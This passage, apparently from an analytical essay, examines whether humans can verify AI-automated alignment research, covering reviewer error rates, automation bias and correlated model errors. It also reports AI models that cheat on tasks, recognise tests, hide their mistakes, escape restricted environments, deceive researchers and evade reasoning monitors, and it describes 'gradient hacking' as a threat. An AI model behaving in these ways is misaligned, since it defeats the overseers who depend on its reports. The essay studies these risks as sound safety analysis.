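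The merge rate is especially weak evidence because it depends on the same reviewers whose attention is in doubt. Reverts are better evidence, but someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change. Crashes and customer complaints help software companies notice some faults. A false conclusion about a model's honesty doesn't cause a crash, so a safety team with equally flat figures would have less reason to be reassured.

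Reviewers of open-source AI projects also seem to be commenting less. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, counted human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code. By mid-2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Cleaner code would also attract fewer comments, so this doesn't prove that reviewers are paying less attention. But some researchers admit to paying less attention, including Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, whom the paper quotes as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

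### How many errors careful readers find

Medical journals have measured what reviewers catch by planting errors in manuscripts. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper that a journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied noticed two errors on average. None found more than five, according to the review article *The Peer Review Process*.

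*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. Each reviewer received three papers, each containing nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% overall. Some had training between papers, but it hardly helped. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, similarly concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

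*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that these reviewers spent just under two hours on a manuscript in a trial of training for *BMJ* reviewers, so they were not just skimming. Reviewers also miss real errors, not only artificial ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

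The 30% figure probably understates how well reviewers screen out papers with many errors. A reviewer who has found two fatal flaws can reject the paper without listing the other seven, so such papers have a fairly good chance of rejection. But if a report has only one serious error, a reviewer who misses it has no other serious error to catch. A favourable review is also more likely than a rejection to come from someone who missed the problem. In Schroter's trial, the reviewers who did not reject a paper found fewer of its errors. The easiest error to spot was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the paper pointed it out, against fewer than 40% of the others.

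Adding reviewers helps less than it might seem, because reviewers tend to notice the same errors. If each one found a random 30% of the errors, three would find 66% between them and ten would find 97%. Suppose instead that there are nine errors, and each reviewer has a 62.5% chance of spotting each of four and a 4% chance of spotting each of the other five, which also averages 30%. Three reviewers would then find 49%, and ten would find only 63%.

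An alignment team might catch more or less than the 30% of errors that *BMJ* reviewers caught. The team can read the code, rerun the experiment and ask the agent questions, none of which the reviewers could do with a manuscript. But its errors could also be harder to find. The journal's staff planted errors they could recognise, whereas training on human approval removes the errors people notice from an agent's report, if Bowkis and colleagues are right.

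### When the AI has already given an answer

A person who reviews an agent's report also reads its conclusion, and people tend to over-rely on automated output, which researchers call "automation bias". *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies of it, with a focus on healthcare, and found that workload, task complexity and time pressure contribute to it. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found it even when people had only one task, typically where checking the answer was complicated. A reviewer with 500 technical reports to get through has a heavy workload, little time, and complex work that is complicated to check.

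The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
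|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group classified fewer than half of the scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so these numbers can't be applied directly to real products. Classifying a scan is also much simpler than judging a research paper. But language models can have a similar effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias while using a state-of-the-art model, even when it was wrong.

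Better AI does not necessarily solve this. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* points out that highly accurate automation makes people more reliant on it and so less able to detect the remaining errors. People also sometimes look at the evidence that the machine is wrong and still miss the error. A log showing that a reviewer opened the data is therefore poor evidence that they checked it.

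Goddard and colleagues list three things that can reduce automation bias: training, holding users accountable, and presenting information instead of a recommendation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, however, reports that interventions have had little success so far. A safety team could still easily try the third remedy by having reviewers interpret an experiment's results before they see the agent's conclusion, though this would make each review slower.

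There is little evidence about how well people check AI-written research itself. In Miao, Pritchard and Zou's experiment, experts passed most of the agents' reports, but they had seen only summaries. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes a blind test of safety researchers that would come closer to measuring a detection rate. According to the paper, the most similar attempt so far had several interpretability teams examine a tampered model. Those teams were looking for what was wrong with a model, which is a different task from finding a mistake in a report about one.

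### What a clean sample can show

A team that can't read everything can read a random sample. Suppose that a share p of all reports contain a serious error, and that a reviewer who reads a faulty report notices the error with probability s. If the team reads n reports, the chance that it finds nothing wrong in any of them is

(1 − ps)ⁿ.

To see how high the error rate could be after a clean sample, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. For all but small samples the answer is close to

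p ≈ 3/(ns).

With perfect reviewers (s = 1), this reduces to the rule that after n checks with no errors found, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. The bound is much weaker when reviewers are imperfect.

| Reviewers' detection rate | Upper bound on the error rate after 100 clean reports |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 3% | 100% |

In the last row, finding no errors in 100 reports is compatible with every report being wrong. To bring the bound down to 1% with a detection rate of 30%, a team would have to read 1,000 reports without finding an error. At two hours per report, that would take the team in the first example 20 months.

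Bodkin and colleagues use the same reasoning to calculate how many audits a company needs. If 5% of projects would fail an audit, 90 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. This assumes that an audit always recognises a failure. If audits recognised only 30% of failures, the company would need about 305 audits.

The formula can also help a team choose between quick and thorough reading. With 200 hours, a team could spend two hours on each of 100 reports and catch 30% of errors, or ten hours on each of 20 reports and catch 90%. If reviewers find no errors, quick reading limits the error rate to 10%, and thorough reading to about 15%. But suppose some faults show up only when a reviewer reruns the experiment, which takes the full ten hours. Quick reading can't find those faults, so it puts no limit on how common they are, while thorough reading still limits them to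 about 15%.

This is the main weakness of using an average detection rate. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of coding bugs but never catch a misinterpreted proxy. If they found no errors in 100 reports, they could conclude that at most about 3% of reports have coding bugs, but they would learn nothing about how many misinterpret a proxy. In the earlier honesty-test example, a reviewer who didn't know that the model recognised the questions' format could have read 10,000 such reports and approved them all.

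A team can estimate its detection rate by planting errors, as the *BMJ* did. This is well worth doing because a team that catches 10% should trust its reviews much less than one that catches 80%. But a team can only plant the kinds of errors that somebody has thought of, and it may catch a far smaller share of the others.

### Could people get by with less reading?

AI reviewers could make up for the shortage of human reviewers by reading all 500 reports. If they caught 80% of the errors, 100 would get through instead of about 485, but nobody knows whether they would catch that many. In Ryan Greenblatt's work for Redwood Research, misleading write-ups sometimes convinced the AI reviewers he used, and copies of one model may miss the same errors.

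Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding unless someone proves it adequate. That seems too strict, since human reviewers who miss 70% of major errors would not meet that standard either. A fairer test would compare people, AI reviewers and the two together on the same planted errors. People would still have to choose the errors and decide which of an AI reviewer's objections are fatal. Methods such as debate between AIs are meant to help with that second decision.

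Mathematics has a much better substitute for reading, the proof assistant. This is a program that checks a proof written in a formal language one step at a time, and accepts it only if every step follows from the ones before. Bowkis and colleagues include convincing but false proofs among the errors that current models make. Barring bugs in the checker, a proof assistant catches all of these, and it can check 500 proofs almost as easily as 50. Automation bias doesn't matter, because no person has to judge whether a proof is correct.

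A person still has to check that a formally proved theorem means what it is supposed to mean. Suppose an agent proves that a model trained in a certain way never states anything it believes to be false. A formal proof needs an exact definition of "believes", and the agent might define it as a score above 0.5 on a probe. The proof could be correct but only establish a fact about the probe's scores, and earlier probes turned out to track things like the opinion of a fictional expert. A theorem can also rest on assumptions that no real system meets. Checking the statement and its definitions may take an hour where checking the proof would have taken a month, but it requires the kind of judgement that people find hard. Most alignment results also come from experiments, so they have no theorem to check.

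The last option is to review only the results that decisions depend on. If the decision to deploy the next model depends on 20 of the 500 reports, the team can spend five of its 100 hours on each, which is more than it could spend before it had any agents. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose work partly like this. Independent auditors choose important pieces of research, along with some at random, and question the people responsible for up to about 90 minutes. Those people must explain the research without help from AI, and if they can't, the company must hold back any release that depends on it.

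Nobody has tried these audits at an AI company yet. They would catch teams that had stopped following what their agents do, and teams need to follow that work to catch many other problems. But people can understand a study and still believe its false conclusion. The proposed standard also doesn't require teams to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, since nobody in the industry can reliably do that. This is reasonable, but it means the team with the flawed honesty test could pass.

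Concentrating on 20 reports also assumes that the team knows which 20 matter. Those 20 may depend on datasets and software from the other 480. A decision can also depend on what the summary left out. Suppose six of the other reports found signs of deception, and the agent that wrote the summary considered them unimportant. Reviewing the 20 cited reports would not reveal this, and a random sample of 30 of the others would have only about a one in three chance of including any of the six.

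## What happens when automated research builds on its own unverified results?

A mistake that reviewers miss can do more damage once other research depends on it. When each result relies on the one before, an early error can undermine all the later results. Parallel studies don't rely on one another, but they can all be wrong if they share a false assumption.

### Errors along a chain

Suppose a safety argument needs 20 results, and each is right with probability 0.95 if the ones before it are right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If reviewers catch and correct 80% of the errors, the error rate per result falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that all 20 are right rises to 82%. If they catch only 30%, as the *BMJ*'s reviewers did, it rises to 49%. To get a 95% chance that all 20 are right, reviewers would have to catch about 95% of the errors.

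This model is too pessimistic if later work exposes earlier mistakes. An experiment that relies on a faulty detector may give results so absurd that somebody investigates. If each later study has a 10% chance of exposing any given earlier mistake, and the agents then fix it, the chance that all 20 results are right rises from 36% to about 64% without any review. Most of the surviving errors will be near the end of the chain, because few later studies could have exposed them. Results near the end are also the closest to the overall safety assessment.

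Bowkis and colleagues agree that science usually corrects itself this way. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to give it up. But self-correction works best where hypotheses are easy to test, and in alignment a developer might deploy a misaligned system before any later study exposes the mistake.

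The model is too optimistic if later work tends to agree with earlier work even when the earlier work is wrong. Suppose an early result is wrong and each run of a follow-up experiment has a 50% chance of contradicting it. An agent might blame any contradiction on a bug in its own code, and accept it only after three contradictory runs in a row. It would then report the contradiction one time in eight. The other seven times, its report would look like independent confirmation of a false result.

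Nobody seems to have measured how often research agents build on their own unverified results, but there are worrying signs. An agent merged a cheating approach into Ryan Greenblatt's project without clearly flagging it. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, suspects that agents pick up on bad behaviour in earlier outputs and then behave worse themselves. He also found them reluctant to test whether a whole system works, preferring narrow tests they were confident of passing. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of eight systems on 100 research tasks, concluded that agents lack the ability to check what they produced against what they found and to act when the findings don't support it.

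Experiments on much simpler tasks, such as keeping a running total, show that a model's errors can also cause more errors directly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model makes more mistakes when it can see its own earlier ones. Showing the model only its most recent steps helped, but telling it to check itself did not fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models are no less prone to this, but letting a model reason before it answers removes the effect. Current research agents do reason, so this problem may not affect them much.

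One remedy is to check each result before anything else depends on it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although none of the results had passed verification. The agent's claims matched the verified results only when the software forced results through verification. Eight tasks is a very small sample, and verification can still miss errors if it uses a poor measure.

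### When the measure itself is wrong

Some results matter far more than others because much other work depends on them, and metrics are the clearest example. Humans still choose most of the metrics that agents optimise, such as the share of the performance gap recovered in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment. If agents later invent their own metrics, with flaws that are harder to spot than those in human-designed ones, every study that optimises those metrics will inherit their flaws.

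Optimisation makes this worse because it favours methods that exploit flaws in the metric. Suppose agents try 500 methods, of which five work and 20 only exploit a flaw, and all 25 get top scores. In that case, 80% of the apparent successes are false, even if the metric is accurate for the other 475 methods. The agents will then start the next round from these apparent successes.

Testing the winners on a measure the agents never saw, as Anthropic did in its August study, can expose some of these failures. This test is less reassuring if copies of the same model wrote both that measure and the one the agents saw, since both could have the same flaw.

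SWE-bench Verified shows how long people can rely on a flawed measure, even one that experts have checked. It is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI published it in August 2024 to fix known faults in an earlier version, after three experts had independently reviewed each problem. Scores on it became a standard part of announcements of new models.

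On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Many tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a function name, and others checked for features missing from the description. These faults made at least 16% of the whole benchmark extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly.

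The audit also found that recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all been trained on some of the problems or solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce a comment from one solution word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

These faults pushed scores in opposite directions, which may have helped to hide them. Bad tests rejected correct code, while models that had memorized a solution could pass even a bad test. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, an increase that doesn't look suspicious. All the models were tested on the same faulty benchmark and had been trained on some of the solutions, so the agreement between competing companies' results was weak evidence that the scores were accurate.

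OpenAI still thinks the scores were a strong signal of progress at first. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which frontier models went from solving 23.3% of the problems to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too. It is much easier to measure whether a program works than whether a model is honest, so a flawed alignment metric could well last longer.

### One assumption behind many studies

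Evidence about safety can have the same weakness. Suppose ten studies look for signs that Agent N+1 is scheming, and all ten find nothing. Each study had a 0.9 probability of finding nothing if the agent is safe and a 0.45 probability if the agent is scheming. Before the studies, the developers thought the two possibilities were equally likely.

If the studies are independent, each pass doubles the odds that the agent is safe. Ten passes multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves a 0.1% chance that it is scheming.

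Now add a 20% chance that all ten studies share a false assumption, for example that the agent can't tell a test from real use. If the assumption is false, a scheming agent passes each study with probability 0.9, just as a safe one would. A scheming agent's chance of passing all ten studies, divided by a safe agent's chance, is then

0.8 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.2 ≈ 0.201.

The chance that the agent is scheming is therefore 0.201/1.201, or about 17%.

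| Studies, all passed | Chance of scheming if independent | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 17% |

More studies of the same kind shrink only the first term of the sum. The 0.2 remains, so the odds for safety can't exceed 5 to 1. One more study that doesn't rely on the assumption, but is otherwise no more powerful, would cut the chance of scheming from 17% to 9%. Evidence that halved the 20% would have about the same effect. A developer with ten such results should therefore test the assumption instead of repeating the studies.

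The 20% chance of a false assumption is invented, and the answer depends almost entirely on it. If it were 1%, the chance of scheming would be about 1% instead of 17%, which is still about 11 times what someone would calculate by treating the studies as independent.

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion, but if the safeguards always fail together, it is 10%. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many ways of failing, with notable differences. They argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the others, even if it fails more often.

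Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated uncertainty to the weights, training data and reward models that agents share, and also to reviewers' common biases and the methods and concepts of whole research programmes. Some of these links are obvious, such as two papers that use the same interpretability technique. Others are hard to find even by comparing every pair of papers. For example, if three coins are rigged so that the number of heads is always even, any two of them look independent, but together they determine the third.

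### From Agent N to Agent N+1

A plan in which each agent helps to align the next relies on a chain of safety assessments that must all be right. If each of ten assessments has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is 60%. Correlation between the errors raises that chance, because it concentrates them in fewer cases. If the assessments were always right or wrong together, the chance would be 95%. But correlation does harm among parallel studies, where the developer hopes that at least one study will catch the problem.

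However, correlated assessments make past success a poor guide to the future. The assumption that agents can't recognise tests might hold for Agents 1 to 6 and fail for Agent 7. The developers would then have made six good assessments before the bad one. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a new agent that learns "gradient hacking", or manipulating its own training. Every paper whose conclusions assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time.

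Later agents are also likely to inherit earlier agents' metrics and datasets. An honesty metric that Agent 3 invented could still be in use when Agent 8 is assessed. By then, hundreds of results might depend on it, and replacing it would take a lot of work.

A more hopeful possibility is that each generation gets better at assessing the next. Greenblatt calls this a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first AIs that people defer to are aligned, wise and competent enough to make sure that their successors are too. If the chance of a wrong assessment started at 5% and halved with each generation, the chance that every assessment was right would level off at about 90%. Greenblatt worries that making further deference go well is itself an open-ended task that is hard to check, and he finds that current models perform worst on tasks of this kind.

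### Would a different model catch the mistakes?

The most obvious way to make errors less correlated is to have another company's model check the work, and there is good evidence that this works better than having a model check itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that checkers from a different model family generally improved results more. Checking helped less when the two models' answers were more similar. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even though the researchers hid who had written it.

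How much a second model adds depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Researchers measure this with the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always err together. A panel of k models contains about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was worth 2.2 independent judges, and at that level of correlation even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of that quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

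In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had more recent models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 92% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

| Panel | Models or judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
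| Seven model families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models and five open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Adding weaker models made the frontier panel more independent, but not always more accurate. On the dataset in the table, a majority vote of the three frontier models was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for the mixed panel. On a second dataset, the mixed panel did better.

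Using a model from another company made little difference in this experiment. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of models and found that those from the same developer made somewhat more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. If this trend continues, using different models to check each other will become less useful as models become more capable, which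 is when people will most need those checks.

Models may also make more similar errors than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters, taken from earlier research, is 0.1 to 0.3.

Taking a vote can even be less accurate than relying on the best model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote rejected an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

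In these experiments, models mostly chose between a few given answers, and Kohli counted any disagreement with the majority of 100 people as an error, though some questions were ambiguous. A checker that reruns an experiment could do much better than one that votes. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a model can find its own mistakes because it can concentrate on a single claim, look up evidence it missed the first time and investigate where several attempts disagree.

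I would still expect different models to help more with coding mistakes than with shared assumptions.

A checker from another company has probably read the same alignment papers and may not question an assumption that the whole field makes.

### Mapping the evidence or condensing it

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest borrowing belief networks from the engineers who write safety cases. A belief network is a diagram in which arrows show which claims bear on which others, and probabilities show how strongly. The calculation with ten studies is a small example, with one node for whether the agent is scheming and another for whether the assumption holds, both pointing to all ten studies.

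Drawing the network forces whoever writes a safety assessment to list each shared assumption and put a number on it, which makes the number easier to challenge. But 500 reports form 124,750 pairs, and any of these could be correlated. A network also can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed. A catch-all node could represent the possibility that some unknown false assumption would let a scheming agent pass every study. If that node had a probability of only 5%, then starting from even odds, the odds for safety could not exceed 20 to 1.

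Their other proposal, "compactification", is to condense the research. An agent would periodically produce a few new pieces of research to capture the lessons of the whole body of work. A separate agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new pieces alone, and developers could train the first agent to make those predictions more accurate. People would have far less to check and fewer correlations to track. This would also go further than having an agent select the most important existing papers, which requires trusting its judgement of what matters.

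Bowkis and colleagues list this as an idea for future research, but its scoring rule rewards a faithful account of the original conclusions whether or not they are true. If all the original studies relied on the assumption that the model couldn't recognise a test, the condensed ones could rely on it too and still get a perfect score. They might not even mention the assumption, because the second agent might already believe it and not need to be told. Asking the second agent to predict the results of new experiments would be a better check, as long as those experiments don't rely on the same assumption.

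## How do deployment deadlines affect what safety research finds?

Most checks on delegated research assume that the people running them want to know the answer. A developer with a launch date also prefers a particular answer, and this preference can change its research findings even if everyone involved is honest.

### How a preference gets into the results

Suppose a safety test has 20 variants with different wording or scenarios, and an unsafe model passes any one of them by chance 5% of the time. If the variants are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is

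1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

An agent can run all 20 variants of a test in an afternoon and report one that the model passed. It may have a decent reason for choosing that variant, such as that it had the most realistic wording.

The table shows how much such a report is worth as evidence, assuming a safe model passes each variant 90% of the time and the team initially considers safe and unsafe equally likely.

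| Variants tried, one pass reported | Chance that an unsafe model passes at least one | Chance that the model is unsafe, given the pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% |
| 20 | 64% | 39% |
| 50 | 92% | 48% |

Someone who sees only the pass will think there is a 5% chance that the model is unsafe, but one pass picked from 50 variants is almost no evidence of safety. Running 20 variants does no harm if the report includes all 20 results, because a safe model would pass about 18 and an unsafe one about one, which makes the two easy to tell apart.

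Rerunning failed tests can do similar damage, though it looks like extra care. The agent in the earlier example believed a contradiction only after three runs in a row. If a team likewise accepts a failure only after three in a row, an unsafe model that would pass a single run 10% of the time passes 27% of the time.

The team's results can be biased even if it is right every time it explains a bad one away. Suppose 20 of its tests have bugs, ten that make the model look worse than it is and ten that make it look better. Engineers who look for bugs only when a result is bad will fix the first ten and leave the rest, which makes the average result too favourable.

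Developers also retrain a model that fails a safety test, as they should, and stop when it passes. The harder the problem is to fix, the weaker the evidence a pass provides. Suppose each round of retraining has a 10% chance of fixing the model, a fixed model always passes, and an unfixed one has a 5% chance of passing in each round. About 31% of the models that eventually pass will still be unsafe. If each round has only a 1% chance of fixing the model, that share rises to about 83%.

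A developer that can choose among several metrics can usually find one that shows an improvement, even when there is none. A model that is no more honest than its predecessor has about a 97% chance of beating it on at least one of five independent honesty measures. All these habits add to the bias in Ioannidis's formula.

### Drug trials and the *Challenger* launch

The 2017 version of Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviewed 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first finding and low for the second.

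By the usual standards, the sponsored studies were at least as well run as other studies. Cochrane found no difference in how the two groups assigned patients to treatments or followed them up, and the sponsored studies more often did a good job of keeping people from knowing who was getting which treatment. A reviewer with a standard checklist would have missed the bias. Sponsors can still influence how researchers frame the question, design the study, analyse the data and choose what to report, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). The conclusions of sponsored studies were 17% less likely to agree with the studies' own results.

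Bias may not explain the whole gap, because a company has good reason to pay mainly for trials of drugs it already expects to work. Cochrane nevertheless attributes the gap to sponsorship. An AI developer that tests its own model is in much the same position as a drug company, and often no independent studies of the same model exist to compare with its results.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* shows how a deadline can affect a single decision. On 28 January 1986, rubber O-rings failed in cold weather to seal a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke up shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected. Thiokol's managers then talked in private,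 where one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that his side had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally someone had to prove it was safe. The commission also found that managers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear pattern. Including the undamaged flights made the pattern obvious. All four launches below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

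Not everyone blames the launch schedule for the Challenger disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA had come to treat O-ring damage as normal over several years. If she is right, a few more weeks to decide might not have changed anyone's mind.

### Do developers describe their models too favourably?

In an April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would lead readers to expect very well-aligned models, but that he often found the models misaligned. He thinks this is partly because he uses them in an unusual way, and partly because Anthropic fitted them too closely to its own tests and its staff's experience. He says commercial incentives or other biases might explain the rest, but that it is unclear how misleading Anthropic has been.

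Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin on essentially every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt guessed from public evidence alone that the model was somewhat better but not hugely so. One of his reasons was that models misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their ability, and a more capable model finds fewer of the old tasks hard. For example, suppose every model misbehaves on 30% of tasks near its limit and 1% of easier ones. If half the tasks in a fixed test are near the old model's limit but only a tenth are near the new one's, measured misbehaviour falls from 15.5% to 3.9%. The new model still misbehaves on 30% of the tasks it finds hard, and people will want to use it for those tasks.

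The company employee who debated Greenblatt in the comments on the Redwood Research post used a different standard. The employee called current models "pretty aligned" because they don't scheme or persistently pursue harmful goals, which many researchers had feared models this capable would do. But the employee accepted Greenblatt's examples, concluded that the behaviour in them was more common than they had thought, and acknowledged that they had probably underestimated its importance.

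That admission is a reason to be careful about treating staff impressions as evidence of safety. METR has warned that staff surveys about productivity are poorly calibrated. Employees may also have seen too few of the hard, open-ended tasks on which models behave worst to judge alignment well. Greenblatt thinks overfitting a model to its developers' impressions is harder than overfitting it to a benchmark, but certainly possible.

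Another critic, nostalgebraist, argues in *nostalgebraist's shortform* that Anthropic did not scrutinise reassuring results enough. The company knew that Claude 4 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, which could make such results worthless. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic checked how common this was in only one of its evaluations, by counting how often the model mentioned, unprompted, that it was being tested.

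But Anthropic also publishes findings that make its models look bad. It disclosed that early versions of Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, taken steps to conceal their mistakes, which the employee found "a terrifying thing to read in a system card". Another commenter on the Redwood Research post had heard at least a month earlier, from a supplier of training environments, that Anthropic had issued new rules against some of the behaviour Greenblatt described. The commenter then found that Opus 4.7, released a few days after the post, was less likely to finish only part of a task.

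Anthropic had a commercial reason to fix that problem, because customers notice unfinished work more readily than a wrong conclusion in an alignment study.

### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are better evidence that a developer will act on bad news. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August, after an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment, the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

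Later that month, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests and had tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what work it had done.

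OpenAI had strong reasons not to stop. The company says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage (The Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026). By November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

However, security incidents prompted both training pauses, and those incidents would have been hard to dismiss as faulty tests. GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example, because OpenAI's own testing found the problem before release. Even so, business customers would soon have noticed a model that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. None of these cases shows what a developer would do if one study out of 500 found a faint sign of deception a week before launch.

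OpenAI has also announced findings that oblige it to do more. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it declared GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which requires stronger safeguards. But that finding also advertises the model's capability, a benefit the company would not get from finding evidence of misalignment.

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical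 cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra in October and described it as more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and be honest about its limitations.

On 17 November, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

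OpenAI had given poor reporting as one of its reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. The new model may well be better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, since the comparison is with the older GPT-6. But OpenAI found an unwelcome result, published it and released the model anyway. Pressure to ship can thus lower the standard for release without distorting any finding. The resulting risk is known, so outsiders can at least argue about it, which nobody can do with an undetected error.

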